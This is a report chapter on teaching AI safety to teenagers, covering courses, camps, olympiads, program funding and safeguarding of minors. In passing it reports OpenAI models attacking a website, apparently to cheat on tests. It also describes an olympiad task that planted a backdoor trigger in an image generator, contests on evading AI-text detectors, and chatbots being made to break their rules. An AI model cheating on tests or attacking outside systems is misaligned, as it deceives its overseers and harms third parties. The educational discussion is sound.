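Course materials go out of date quickly. *Template Session Plan*, for BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, directs facilitators to an improved version from that June and tells them to copy each activity just before the session because the plans change so often. Few high school programs have the staff to revise their plans this often, but an instructor can put a date and a model's name beside every claim about what AI can do and check those claims the week before teaching them. A slide saying that AI can't carry out a cyberattack without human direction would have been wrong by July 2026. Students who see no example newer than the video game boat, which is now ten years old, may decide that alignment is a problem with video games.

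Updated claims aren't always more alarming. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but he reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit rewards more often. One benchmark found that they do so less often, while two other sources mostly found the opposite. An instructor who teaches as settled that more capable models exploit rewards more often overstates the evidence.

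One-sided reading lists are harder for instructors to notice, especially if they agree with the readings. *Reflections on Lens Academy* is a participant's account of a six-week course built around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The participant, who believed AI safety was important before joining, thought that using a single book made the discussions deeper. In the comments, the founder of Lens called the book imperfect but fairly compelling on the risk of an AI takeover, and mentioned plans to add other material. A teenager who has never heard the opposing case is much less able to spot the gaps. Putting objections near the end of a course has a similar effect. BlueDot's main course examines them in its fourth unit, after a unit on pathways to harm.

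Courses can also be one-sided in the other direction, covering bias and privacy but never mentioning that some leading researchers fear human extinction. Students should know which way their instructor leans. In the notes for an AI safety course at Harvard (2025), Boaz Barak tells students that he also works at OpenAI, invites them to raise any concerns with him or the university, and encourages them to use models from several companies. An instructor at a camp with an effective altruist funder could make a similar statement in one minute.

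Students can learn AI safety jargon without understanding it. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* includes questions for students about the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is the idea that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off. The questions at least ask students to connect each idea to an experience. Without a similar exercise, a teenager may learn the term "instrumental convergence" but be unable to give an example.

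AI Safety USC, a student group at the University of Southern California, aims to give participants the vocabulary of AI risk and time to form their own views instead of deferring to others. Forming those views takes exercises as well as time. At Lens, participants write down everything they remember from a chapter without looking back, say which claims they doubt, and then answer questions about it. An instructor who reads those notes will soon see who has understood the argument and who has only picked up the terms. The method works only if students do the reading, so Abungu's advice not to start with an AI-written summary applies here too.

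Forecasts cause a different problem, because a confident expert can make a guess sound like a fact. BlueDot quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI "could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027". It is worth telling students that Amodei knows the technology extremely well and that his company benefits when people expect it to be powerful. The forecast also includes no probability, and "almost everything" and "shortly after" are too vague to check.

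Students can practice by rewriting a vague prediction about AI as a claim that will turn out true or false, for instance that by the end of 2029 an AI system will do at least 90 percent of a named list of office tasks as well as an experienced worker. They then each estimate the claim's probability and compare answers. If one student says 20 percent and another says 85, the instructor should ask each what they expect to see by the end of next year and keep a record of their answers.

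## Safety and ethics in mainstream AI camps, olympiads and contests

Most teenagers who study AI outside school go to a camp at a nearby university, pay a company for classes or train for a contest, and never take a course on AI risk. The founders of these programs mainly wanted to teach technical skills or bring a wider range of students into computing. Some of the programs are far larger than those dedicated to AI safety. Brazil's national AI olympiad, ONIA, began with over 716,000 participants, according to IIA-LNCC's *ONIA*, while Leaf graduated 684 Finalists in 2026. One safety lesson in a contest of that size would reach more teenagers than all the dedicated programs combined have taught.

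### What the camps schedule

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a research institute that runs camps at several American universities, gives ethics the most time. Its three-week 2026 camp at Maryland cost $600. Students learned Python at home for the first week and spent the other two on campus. The University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Camp* lists two and a half hours of "Trustworthy AI Discussions & Mini-Projects" each morning and three hours of group research each afternoon. Ten mornings come to 25 hours, but field trips and guest speakers take up some of that time, and the mini-projects may be mostly coding.

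An earlier Maryland camp took 26 students from more than 90 applicants. They studied biases in AI and ways to reduce them, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Summer Academy Empowers Future AI Innovators*. In one of the five group projects, students looked inside machine learning models to find out which features of the data drove their decisions. AI safety researchers do similar work to catch systems that reach good answers for bad reasons, but the camp presented it as a way to build trust in AI applications.

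The sister camp at George Washington University had 20 places in 2026. TRAILS lists no fee and gives each student $300 toward transportation and lunch. Students use spreadsheets, Python and generative AI to model decisions in fields such as energy and transportation. The camp includes ethics discussions but doesn't set hours for them. It also asks students to compare an AI system's recommendations with human reasoning and their own models, which is good practice in checking AI output.

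Shorter camps have much less time for safety and ethics. According to Illinois Tech's *AI Explorers*, the 2025 course cost $300 and met on Zoom for four three-hour sessions. The last session covered language processing, large language models and generative AI as well as "security, safety, and ethical use of AI". If safety and ethics took up a third of that session, students spent one of the course's twelve hours on them.

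A longer camp doesn't necessarily teach more about ethics or safety. Carnegie Mellon's *AI Scholars* describes a free four-week residential program, mainly for students with financial need, with activities from nine until five or six on weekdays. The program has seminars on college admissions, financial aid and wellbeing, but its published curriculum lists no unit on ethics or safety. Students do have to take part in discussions about equity, and their group project should use AI "for the betterment of humanity". The faculty may well discuss risks in the core classes, but the curriculum doesn't show whether they do.

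AI4ALL, a nonprofit co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, ran a three-month research fellowship for 14 former students of its summer programs at Stanford and Berkeley. AI4ALL's *High Schoolers Lead the Way with AI Research* lists projects that detected toxic language, spotted wildfires and ranked ambulance calls by urgency. The ambulance project would make a good safety lesson, since ranking a call wrongly could delay help for someone who is dying. The account covers what the students built and the tools they learned, but not whether they discussed such mistakes.

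Inspirit AI, which charges for its courses, has taught students from more than 70 countries in groups of about six. Its *AI Camp Taught by Stanford and MIT Researchers* advertises projects in health care, finance and other fields, and promises to improve college applications. The page mentions ethics only in testimonials from a school principal, who praises the emphasis on it, and a former student, who says she enjoyed "dwelling on ethical questions". Parents have to request the curriculum to find out more.

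| Program | Length | Price | Places | Published safety and ethics content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS, Maryland (2026) | 3 weeks, 2 of them on campus | $600 | 26 in an earlier year | Up to 25 hours on trust and ethical dilemmas; bias and explainability in an earlier year |
| TRAILS, George Washington (2026) | 3 weeks, 2 of them on campus | No fee listed; $300 in support | 20 | Ethics discussions without set hours; social impacts in the final project |
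| Illinois Tech (2025) | 12 hours online | $300 | Not listed | Part of one session, on security, safety and ethical use |
| Carnegie Mellon (2026) | 4 weeks, residential | Free | Not listed | No unit named; discussions about equity |
| AI4ALL research fellowship | 3 months | Not listed | 14 | No unit named; one project on toxic language |
| Inspirit AI (2025) | Not listed | Not listed | Groups of about 6 | Ethics mentioned in testimonials |

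None of these programs lists alignment or loss of control as a topic. Illinois Tech's "security" and "safety" could include misuse, such as fraud with cloned voices, but the other programs describe ethics as bias, trust, equity or responsible use. To find out whether a program teaches more than it lists, parents and funders can ask an organizer for an example of an AI system that did something its developers didn't intend, and ask what students do with that example.

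There is little published evidence on whether this content works. One of the Maryland camp's organizers said that students gained "an understanding of the impact that AI technology has on our society". All of AI4ALL's fellows said they felt confident enough to start their own AI projects, but confidence about building AI has little to do with noticing its faults. A camp could easily test whether students learn to notice faults by giving them the same description of a flawed system on the first and last days and comparing how many problems they find.

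### The international olympiad

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is an annual contest for high school students, modeled on the mathematics olympiad. It had almost 200 contestants in its first year, 2024, and 310 in 2025. Attendance figures for the August 2026 contest differ. The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) gives more than 500 students from 106 countries, while Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) gives over 400 from 103 countries and territories.

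IOAI says in its mission statement that it fosters dialogue about AI's "opportunities and ethical challenges", and contestants swear an oath to work with AI ethically. However, its 2025 syllabus lists dozens of topics, from linear regression to image generators, and none covers ethics, safety or robustness (how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions) (IOAI, 2025). The closest is overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. The 2026 syllabus also omits ethics, safety and robustness, and under its rules unlisted topics "are considered excluded". IOAI also dropped the basics of AI agents from the 2026 version, although agents cause many of the problems that safety researchers now study.

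The problems match the syllabus. IOAI lists the six individual tasks in 2025 as "Radar", "Chicken Counting", "Concepts", "Restroom Icon Matching", "Antique Painting Authentication" and "Pixel Efficiency", and none of these titles suggests a safety problem. One task that year, a detector for synthetic speech, was plainly relevant to misuse, but IOAI set it in GAITE, an easier contest for countries new to science olympiads. GAITE had 16 participants, according to MBZUAI's *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI* (2025), and they couldn't win medals.

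The team event comes closer to testing robustness. In 2026, teams programmed robots in a simulation, and the ten best then had to make their programs work on real machines. A robot that works in simulation can fail when the floor is slippery or its camera picks up an odd shadow, so the event rewards students who prepare for conditions they haven't seen. Teams win trophies, but only the individual contest counts toward medals.

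In 2024, an olympiad set a task close to a safety problem without treating it as one. Contestants had to alter an image generator so that it added a fire hydrant whenever someone asked for a picture of a cow. This resembles what security researchers call a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the user's request contains a trigger. In a ten-minute discussion afterward, the students could have considered how a user would notice such a change and what an attacker might hide instead of a hydrant.

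### National olympiads

The American olympiad is as technical as the international one. IOAI's *USA North America AI Olympiad 2026 Round 2 successfully held* (2026) reports that nearly 200 students worked on transformers, image generators, image classification, and two problems that applied AI to physics and scientific computing. No task dealt with safety or ethics. An unofficial guide, *About the USA AI Olympiad*, summarizes a syllabus that extends to graph neural networks and Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory. The guide doesn't mention safety or ethics either.

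Poland's olympiad has set several safety problems, judging by the dates in a community collection called *awesome ioai tasks*. Its 2024 tasks included adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model misread it, and recognizing images unlike anything in the training data. In 2025, contestants had to detect false statements from a language model and generate explanations for credit scores. All of these have practical safety uses. For example, a bank customer who gets an explanation can challenge a mistake, and a medical system that detects that an image is unfamiliar can pass it to a doctor.

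These tasks don't seem to have reduced Poland's medal count. The University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* reports that Polish students won seven individual medals in Beijing in 2025, including one student who was world champion. All eight members of the 2026 team won gold or silver.

Among the other contests in the collection, one national olympiad set a problem on ethics alongside three technical ones. Romania's olympiad had students distinguish human writing from AI writing, while a regional contest in 2025 had them produce AI text that detectors would miss. Security courses teach students to attack systems because this is a standard way to find weaknesses. But contestants who earn points for fooling a detector, without discussing who else might want to do so, mainly learn the technique.

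### Government contests

ONIA, the Brazilian olympiad, starts with a basic cycle that introduces AI and aims to encourage "critical thinking about the topic", according to IIA-LNCC's *Registrations open for the 1st National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (ONIA BRASIL)*. A practical cycle then prepares the best students for international contests. The basic cycle assumes no experience and lets students use ChatGPT. It would be a good place for safety questions because all participants take it, and the many who go no further may never study AI again.

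The Brazilian state of Goiás has an AI contest for students from ninth grade to the end of high school. Governo de Goiás' *Edital da Olimpíada de Inteligência Artificial Aplicada 2025* (2025) lists practical challenges in computer vision, language processing and tabular data, which are roughly the categories of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI). As more countries create contests that lead to the IOAI, its syllabus will influence far more students than the few hundred who attend. Persuading its committee to add one safety topic might therefore achieve more than founding another camp.

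### Why the scoring matters

A computer can mark a model's accuracy in seconds. In the IOAI rules for 2025, contestants submit code, a model or its predictions, and the organizers convert the result to a score:

score = 100 × (student's result − baseline) ÷ (top result − baseline)

The baseline is a simple solution, often supplied with the task. The top result is the best contestant's result or 90 percent of the organizers' own, whichever is higher. If the baseline is 60 percent accurate, the top result is 90 percent and a student reaches 85 percent, the student's score is 100 × 25 ÷ 30, or about 83.

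Translators prepare the tasks before each round, but nobody has to read or translate the answers, so students from a hundred countries can compete in their own languages. An essay on whether a hospital should use a certain AI system would need judges in dozens of languages, or else favor students who write well in English. Half of the contestants win medals, so a few points can decide who gets one. Team leaders can appeal, and an accuracy of 85 percent is much easier to defend than a 6 out of 10 for moral reasoning.

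The *Call For Tasks* for the 2027 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) requires every practical proposal to include code that evaluates the answers. It favors problems that are original, need several insights and run in under ten minutes. Ethics isn't among the criteria, and a practical proposal about judging risk would usually fail because its answers are hard to grade with code. But the call also welcomes pen-and-paper theoretical tasks, so a proposer could ask students to explain why a particular safety test would miss a particular fault.

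Olympiad judges have sometimes assessed work without a scoring formula. In the 2024 team event, students designed an album cover and music video for a Bulgarian pop star. Judges could similarly rank ten-minute presentations on whether to release an AI system. Team events suit this kind of judging better than individual ones because they have fewer entries and no medals at stake.

A contest as large as ONIA, with its 716,000 participants, has to use questions that a computer can mark. If two judges each spend 15 minutes on every essay, an essay prize with 1,000 entries takes 500 hours to judge. Judging an essay from every ONIA participant would take 358,000 hours, or about 180 people working full time for a year.

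### A safety task that a computer can mark

A well-designed task can test robustness with ordinary olympiad scoring. In a hypothetical example, contestants train a model to tell from a photo whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous. They get 10,000 photos, 5,000 of each kind. In 90 percent of the photos, edible mushrooms are on a kitchen table and poisonous ones are on a forest floor. In the other 10 percent, the backgrounds are swapped. The organizers don't tell contestants about this pattern.

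A model can do well on such photos by recognizing kitchens, so the organizers grade it on hidden photos in which each kind of mushroom appears equally often on both backgrounds. The second of the three models in the table is right 98 percent of the time on the usual background and 50 percent on the other. The scores are based on an assumed baseline of 50 percent and an assumed top result of 86 percent.

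| What the model uses | Accuracy on photos like the training set | Accuracy after the shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Background and mushroom | 93% | 74% | 67 |
| Mushroom only | 86% | 86% | 100 |

Conventional marking would rank the mushroom-only model last. After the shift it ranks first, and the marks of the other two reflect the danger they would pose to someone picking mushrooms in a forest.

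Careful students can solve the task because the training set contains 1,000 photos with the unusual background. If a student sorts the photos by background and counts each of those 1,000 nine times, the background no longer predicts the label, and the model has to learn from the mushrooms themselves. Students who look only at overall accuracy will see no reason to do this. If the contest shows provisional scores, the organizers should calculate them on photos like those in the training set, so that students have to find the problem themselves.

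This task would fit the current IOAI syllabus, which includes image classification and data augmentation. Under the 2027 call, data should suit the task, but there is an exception for tasks about problems in the data. Organizers would first have to test the task with large pre-trained vision models, since such a model might ignore the backgrounds without any work by the student.

A second version lets the model answer "unsure". A right answer earns 1 point, "unsure" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average:

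*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

This is positive only when *p* is above 80 percent, so the model should otherwise answer that it is unsure. Students have to find out both how often their model is right and how reliable its confidence is.

The computer still can't judge whether a 4-point penalty is large enough, which is the most interesting question. Someone about to eat the mushroom would want far more than 80 percent confidence. With a 99-point penalty, the model would answer only when it was more than 99 percent confident, but it might say "unsure" to almost everything and be useless. Contestants could choose a penalty and defend it in a paragraph, and judges would read only the finalists' paragraphs.

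Robustness is only one part of AI safety, and companies want robust products anyway. A student could win this contest without hearing about misuse or about systems that pursue the wrong goal. Still, the task teaches that a system can score well and have a serious fault, and it reaches students who came to compete and might never sign up for a course on risk.

Another reason for the olympiad to add such tasks is that students need practice checking models if AI systems are going to build them. In 2025, the organizers gave contestants only a weak AI assistant because they feared that students would ask a better one to solve everything. In 2026, they added a separate track in which AI systems attempt the same kind of problems without human help.

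### Contests about AI safety

Contests on AI safety can cover alignment and policy directly, but people usually have to judge the entries. Among programs for teenagers, Non-Trivial's Demo Days come closest to such a contest, with outside scorers and $10,000 scholarships. However, not every project is about AI, and only fellows in the program can enter.

An essay prize is the cheapest kind of contest to open to everyone, but judges would have to question the finalists about their work, as they would for research projects. Interviewing 20 finalists by video for ten minutes each would take just over three hours. Judges should also publish their criteria in advance. A prize for the most convincing essay on AI risk would mostly attract students who think the risk is high, or are willing to say so. Judges can reward skeptics just as highly if they give points for a precise claim, accurate evidence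 and a fair account of the best objection.

Hackathons, in which small teams build or test something over a weekend, are better suited to technical students. The time limit favors work with a quick, visible result, such as getting a chatbot to break one of its rules. A team that finds that a promising safety method doesn't work may have learned more but will have less to show, so organizers could offer a separate prize for the best negative result.

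### Whether present harms suit teenagers better

An organizer can reasonably prefer to teach only about existing harms. A 15-year-old may have seen a fake image of a classmate or had a chatbot invent a source for an essay, and can do something about both. Researchers still disagree about loss of control over AI, and some students find it frightening, partly because they can do nothing about it. Instructors also teach best what they know. Faculty at TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI, can probably teach bias and explainability much better than arguments about superintelligence.

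But some harms that were once considered future ones are now present. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked an outside website, apparently to cheat on tests, so an instructor can teach that incident as a present harm. A student who spends four weeks learning to build AI at a leading university, and never hears that some prominent researchers fear losing control of it, may conclude that no serious person has that fear.

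How much safety material to include depends mostly on the time available. In a one-hour session like Illinois Tech's, present harms are the better topic, because a rushed account of existential risk would leave students alarmed or amused. The Maryland camp has up to 25 hours of discussions and mini-projects, so it could give one morning to loss of control, including the case against worrying about it, and still have nine-tenths of that time for other topics.

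Olympiads have no lessons, but the international one gives students a month before they travel to work on practice problems that don't count toward medals. In 2026, one problem was to train a delivery robot to fetch a package and take it to the right place without hitting obstacles. The organizers could add a question to a problem like this, asking students what the robot could do that would earn full marks but still make its owner switch it off.

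## Paying for a program

Atlas and Non-Trivial charged students nothing, and Leaf lets families pay what they can, so donors have covered most of the cost of these programs. Two of the largest donors stopped giving within two years of each other.

### What a place costs

The cost per student depends on which students the organizer counts. Leaf's early 2024 cohort cost about £30,000. That was about £250 (around $320) for each student who completed the main level, whom Leaf then called a Fellow, but only about £40 for each completion at any level, including the lightest. A funder who compares the £40 with another program's cost per full participant will think Leaf is far cheaper than it is.

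Leaf reports that Non-Trivial's two programs cost about $300,000 to run in 2026. That comes to $2,400 for each of the 125 Fellows who finished, but the money also paid for a first stage that 417 students completed.

In this table, Leaf's 2026 costs are its tuition income minus the surplus it reported. The SPARC row uses an earlier Open Philanthropy grant and assumes 30 students a year and no other donors.

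| Program | Money counted | Divided by | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, early 2024 | £30,000 | About 120 Fellows | £250 |
| Leaf, early 2024 | £30,000 | About 750 completions of any level | £40 |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | About $35,000, direct costs only | 320 certificates | $110 |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | About $40,000, direct costs only | 364 certificates | $110 |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | $300,000 | 125 Fellows | $2,400 |
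| Non-Trivial, 2026 | $300,000 | 417 first-stage completions | $720 |
| SPARC, two summers | $560,000 | About 60 places | $9,300 |
| Atlas, 2022, scholarships only | Up to $5.55 million | 111 Fellows | Up to $50,000 |

On these figures, one place at SPARC cost as much as places for 29 Leaf Fellows in 2024. Per hour, SPARC cost only about seven times as much ($93 against $13), because a camper can spend 100 hours on the program and a Leaf student spends about 25.

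Non-Trivial also gave Fellows $63,000 in project grants and scholarships in 2026. If the $300,000 includes this money, about a fifth of the budget went directly to students.

### Atlas and the large grants

Open Philanthropy used to invite people to start programs like these. In one call for proposals, it offered to fund camps, scholarships and workshops for people aged 15 to 25 who seemed especially able to reduce global catastrophic risks. It particularly wanted programs that could reach hundreds or even tens of thousands of people a year. It also called this a sensitive area, because a badly run program could give young people harmful experiences. The call probably predates Atlas, since it lists SPARC and ESPR as examples but not Atlas.

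The Atlas Fellowship offered about 100 students a free summer program and a scholarship of up to $50,000 each. It received $5 million from Open Philanthropy in March 2022. By July, it had another $5 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, according to the EA Forum's page on Atlas. Leaving aside whether that much money is an improper inducement to a teenager, the scholarships were a large expense. Full scholarships for all 111 Fellows would have cost more than Open Philanthropy's first grant.

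Atlas planned to hold the scholarship money in trust until students turned 18 and then have them request what they needed each year for tuition, travel or equipment. One Fellow wrote during the first year that many others hadn't used any of theirs. An organizer who promises scholarships like this has to set the money aside, because students may still be claiming it after the program has closed.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the team that managed the Future Fund resigned. MIT Media Lab lost the funding for a planned student fellowship, which would have covered tuition, a stipend and $25,000 a year in research costs. Atlas Fellowship still had its other donor, Open Philanthropy, which lists two further grants to Atlas, of $1.8 million and $2 million, the second for 2023. That year Atlas offered scholarships of $10,000, which cut the cost of 100 scholarships from $5 million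 to $1 million.

Atlas nevertheless closed in November 2023. In a letter on the Atlas Fellowship website, co-founder Jonas Vollmer cited disappointing results, a wish to work on AI safety, and funding. He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year but now thought that funders were unlikely to pay for it.

Vollmer complained that funding wouldn't support growth, but he didn't write that Atlas had run out of money. A founder content with 100 students a year might have kept it running, so its closure is weak evidence that a camp of that size can't find donors. His disappointment with the results is more worrying for anyone planning a similar program, because he had good reason to present them favorably.

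### When Good Ventures left

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was withdrawing from a handful of unnamed areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. Jamie Harris, who was running Leaf, wrote in a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that Open Philanthropy no longer made community-building grants focused on high school students or minors, and that Leaf was short of money partly for that reason.

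Good Ventures said that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many areas, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. In the online discussion that followed, Moskovitz wrote that he felt responsible for what his grantees did and found this hardest in areas he was less convinced by. He wasn't discussing high school programs, but the explanation would fit them, because they cost little by a large foundation's standards, while one serious incident involving a minor could take up months of a donor's attention.

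SPARC received $180,000 in August 2024, which Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) calls an "exit grant". At the rate of the earlier two-year grant, this would last about eight months. SPARC and ESPR may also have lost support because Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationality community. A commenter on LessWrong listed both among the organizations affected. SPARC survived, and by 2026 it was also appealing for donations on Manifund.

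Non-Trivial had enough money for most of 2025 but not for its full plans. In *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, the organization asked for about $360,000 more for 2025, which would let it accept another 100 Fellows. It also asked for about $1 million for 2026, and wanted those commitments early because it would start deciding on programs and partners in the second quarter of 2025 and needed to keep its staff. A program that waits to raise money until its last grant is nearly spent will probably lose staff before it finds a new donor.

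The Open Philanthropy grantmaker who handled Non-Trivial still recommended it to other donors, saying it met the foundation's cost-effectiveness standard for such work. So a program can lose its funding even if the person who evaluates it is satisfied with it. Organizers should find out early who makes the final decision and whether that person wants to fund work with minors.

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider some areas it had left or declined to enter, including research on whether AI systems deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy did not mention high school programs in the announcement.

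### Carina Initiatives

Carina Initiatives is now the main donor to Leaf and Non-Trivial. According to *Carina Initiatives Inc*, from the funder database Grantable, it is a private foundation in Torrance, California, that started in 2020 and has a staff of six. Its president and three other past or present directors share the surname Taylor, so it may be a family foundation.

Carina Initiatives wants to build a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States. It pays for mathematical games in homes and classrooms, tests that identify able children, faster courses, and enrichment for the strongest students. It argues that America wastes much of its talent. It estimates that how often children with exceptional early mathematical ability go on to invent things varies almost 20-fold depending on the resources they get.

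Most of the organizations Carina supports have nothing to do with AI risk. One is BEAM, which offers free mathematics programs to underrepresented students; BEAM's *Our Supporters* lists Carina among its core donors. Carina also co-led a $16.5 million commitment to National Math Stars, which spends more than $100,000 on each student over ten years, starting as early as third grade.

In a job advertisement for an education nonprofit it supports, Carina Initiatives wrote that AI has brought humanity to the edge of a technological revolution, and that people at the frontiers will above all need to understand AI deeply and communicate with it. Carina presented education as the main challenge in such transitions and did not discuss existential risk. It is therefore probably interested in Leaf and Non-Trivial as ways to find and develop talented students, whatever problem they choose to work on.

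That gives the two programs more freedom than they would have with a donor who wanted AI safety researchers. But Carina could still influence them in other ways. It gives mostly in the United States and mostly to mathematics, while Non-Trivial admits Fellows from many countries and Leaf also teaches history and biology. If Carina ever asked for more American mathematicians, the programs would have to either turn away some of the students they now serve or risk losing their main donor.

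Carina is also much smaller than Good Ventures. ProPublica's summary of Carina's tax filings, *Carina Initiatives Inc*, lists $12.7 million in spending in 2024 and $31.1 million in assets, enough for about two and a half years at that rate. Contributions made up $18.5 million of its $20.3 million in revenue in 2023, so Carina depends on new gifts. Leaf and Non-Trivial now share a legal entity as well as a main donor, so losing Carina would hurt both.

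New organizers can't count on the same support. According to Grantable, Carina finds most of its partners through referrals and usually doesn't answer unsolicited requests. Organizers who find a single large donor can reduce the danger by asking for a year's notice or a final grant if the donor leaves. It also helps to offer students places only after the money for their cohort has arrived.

### Donors who want recruits

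Open Philanthropy funded Atlas as part of its work to grow the community of people reducing catastrophic risks. A program with such a donor has a strong reason to show that its alumni join that community. In their 2026 report, Leaf and Non-Trivial counted more than 40 alumni with a role at an effective altruism or AI safety organization, and over 1,500 referrals of alumni to organizations they consider high-impact.

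These are reasonable things to count, but counting them can affect how staff treat students. A facilitator who knows that next year's grant depends on students entering AI safety careers may encourage an undecided student to choose one and lose interest in a student who wants to be a doctor, perhaps without noticing.

An organizer can lower this pressure by agreeing in advance with the donor to judge the program by results that don't depend on students' career choices. For example, independent readers could judge whether students can explain the best arguments on both sides of the debate about AI risk. A donor who refuses to renew a grant without a certain number of recruits is paying for recruitment, and the organizer should either tell parents so or turn down the money.

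### Tuition

Leaf's AI course was free when it began in 2024, and Leaf offered its graduates mentorship and up to £1,000 for follow-up projects. Parents donated £5,600 around that time, about 19 percent of the cohort's cost. Harris expected such donations to cover 10 to 40 percent of the cost of later online programs.

Leaf now asks for tuition on a sliding scale, and its *Exceptional courses for exceptional students* advertises the courses as "free if needed." Families paid a total of $45,000 in winter 2026 and $59,000 in summer. Leaf gave a free place to everyone who asked for one, including about 40 percent of the roughly 370 students who enrolled in winter. The other 220 or so paid an average of roughly $200, less than the $250 that the University of Connecticut charges for its five-day camp.

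Leaf reported a "net profit" of about $10,000 on its winter cohort and $19,000 on its summer cohort, after subtracting only the costs of running each cohort. These figures leave out expenses Leaf would still have if it canceled a cohort, such as a director's salary, accounting and website maintenance. The combined surplus of about $29,000 would not pay for one full-time director in most of the United States.

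The two surpluses come to about $42 for each of the 684 certificates. If Leaf's shared costs were $150,000 a year, a modest figure chosen for illustration, it would need to award about 3,500 certificates a year to cover them with tuition alone, or five times as many as it awarded in those two cohorts. Raising the average payment would help, but only if families kept enrolling. For now, tuition lets Leaf add students without asking donors to cover the direct cost of each one. This helps protect the courses, because losing a donor would threaten the central staff first.

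Fees can exclude students even when payment is optional. Some families will see the word "tuition" and never apply, and some teenagers will be too embarrassed to ask for a free place. The 40 percent figure shows that many students did ask, but not how many stayed away. An organizer can make asking easier by putting the free option next to the price, requiring no proof of income, and keeping payment information from the people who choose students.

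Charging fees also gives organizers a reason to please parents, many of whom will want help with university admission more than a course on existential risk. Leaf already advertises university preparation and "Oxbridge/Ivy-style learning". If an organizer cuts AI safety lessons to make room for interview practice, the program has probably become too dependent on fees.

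## Keeping participants safe

Before a program starts, the organizer has to decide who is responsible for safety and what staff may do with students. At a residential camp, teenagers spend ten days with adults their parents have mostly never met. In an online course, students may exchange private messages with facilitators only a few years older than they are.

### Official rules

ESPR and PAIR take place in England, where the main official guidance is the Department for Education's *After-school clubs, community activities, and tuition* (2023). It covers anyone who teaches under-18s or runs activities for them outside school without their parents present, including organizers of reasoning camps. Most of it is advice, but it also lists laws that organizers must obey. The government changed the section on criminal record checks in February 2026, so organizers should use the current version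 on its page *Out-of-school settings* (2020). The page also links to free online training that takes about an hour, which is short enough to require of every facilitator.

The government may introduce stricter rules. According to Thirtyone:eight's *Out-of-School Settings (OOSS) Safeguarding* (2025), it asked for evidence in 2025 on three approaches: registration or regulation, accreditation, and better information. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that officials were still analyzing the responses, as the Department for Education's *Children* (2026) records.

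In the United States, the rules vary by state, and camps can also apply for voluntary accreditation. According to the American Camp Association's *List of Changes to the ACA Accreditation Process Guide (2019)* (2025), camps on college campuses are eligible if they last at least three days, so SPARC could apply. Trained volunteers visit for a day while the camp is running. The camp must meet every applicable mandatory standard and reach a passing score in each section. Summer camps get their results by the end of October, so a new camp must run its first summer without accreditation.

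In California, where SPARC meets, *AB506* requires staff and regular volunteers at youth organizations to have a background check and learn to recognize and report child abuse. According to the law firm LCW, a volunteer is "regular" after more than 16 hours with children in a month or 32 in a year. A volunteer instructor who spent six hours a day with students would pass 16 hours on the third day of a camp.

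### Before the first student arrives

An organizer should first appoint a safeguarding lead, a trained adult to whom students, parents and staff can take any concern. The lead writes down each concern, what they did about it and why. If someone accuses a staff member of harming a student, the lead shouldn't investigate, because that could damage a police inquiry. In England the lead calls the local authority designated officer, a council official who handles allegations against people who work with children, and the police if there may have been a crime. At a camp where most of the staff are friends, the lead also needs the authority to send any of them home.

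Friendship also makes vetting harder. The Department for Education advises organizers to get references directly from a current or recent employer and not to rely on friends or relatives. A camp that recruits former students and their friends can easily skip this step because everyone already seems to know the applicant. UK criminal record checks cover only records held in the UK, so an instructor who has lived abroad also needs checks from those countries.

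For accreditation, the American Camp Association requires a criminal record check for new adult staff and an annual check for returning seasonal staff. Two references, a check of work history and an interview count toward the score but aren't mandatory. Guest specialists don't need screening if they are never alone with campers. A camp that relies on this exemption for its evening speakers has to make sure that none of them is alone with a student, for example on a walk after the talk.

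English law used to exempt some people who worked with children under supervision from rules that applied to those who worked unsupervised. The Disclosure and Barring Service's *Change to the definition of regulated activity with children* (2026) announced that this exemption would end on September 1, the last day of PAIR's 2026 camp. Before the 2027 camps, organizers should find out which instructors need a check against the list of people barred from working with children, even if a colleague will always be in the room.

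Rules on one-to-one contact are awkward for these camps because they offer private conversations, such as SPARC's scheduled one-on-one time. The Department for Education advises staff to avoid working alone with a child if they can, and otherwise to tell another adult and stay where others can see them. A mentor and a student can talk on a bench outside the dining hall, but not in a bedroom or a car.

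Organizers also need to ban romantic and sexual relationships between staff and students, because the law may not prohibit them. In England, it is a crime for adults in certain positions of trust, including people who regularly coach or teach in sport or religion, to have sex with someone under 18. Staff at an AI camp may fall outside these categories. The risk is practical because former students sometimes join the staff a year after attending. The ban should cover students who are already 18 and continue for a fixed period after the camp.

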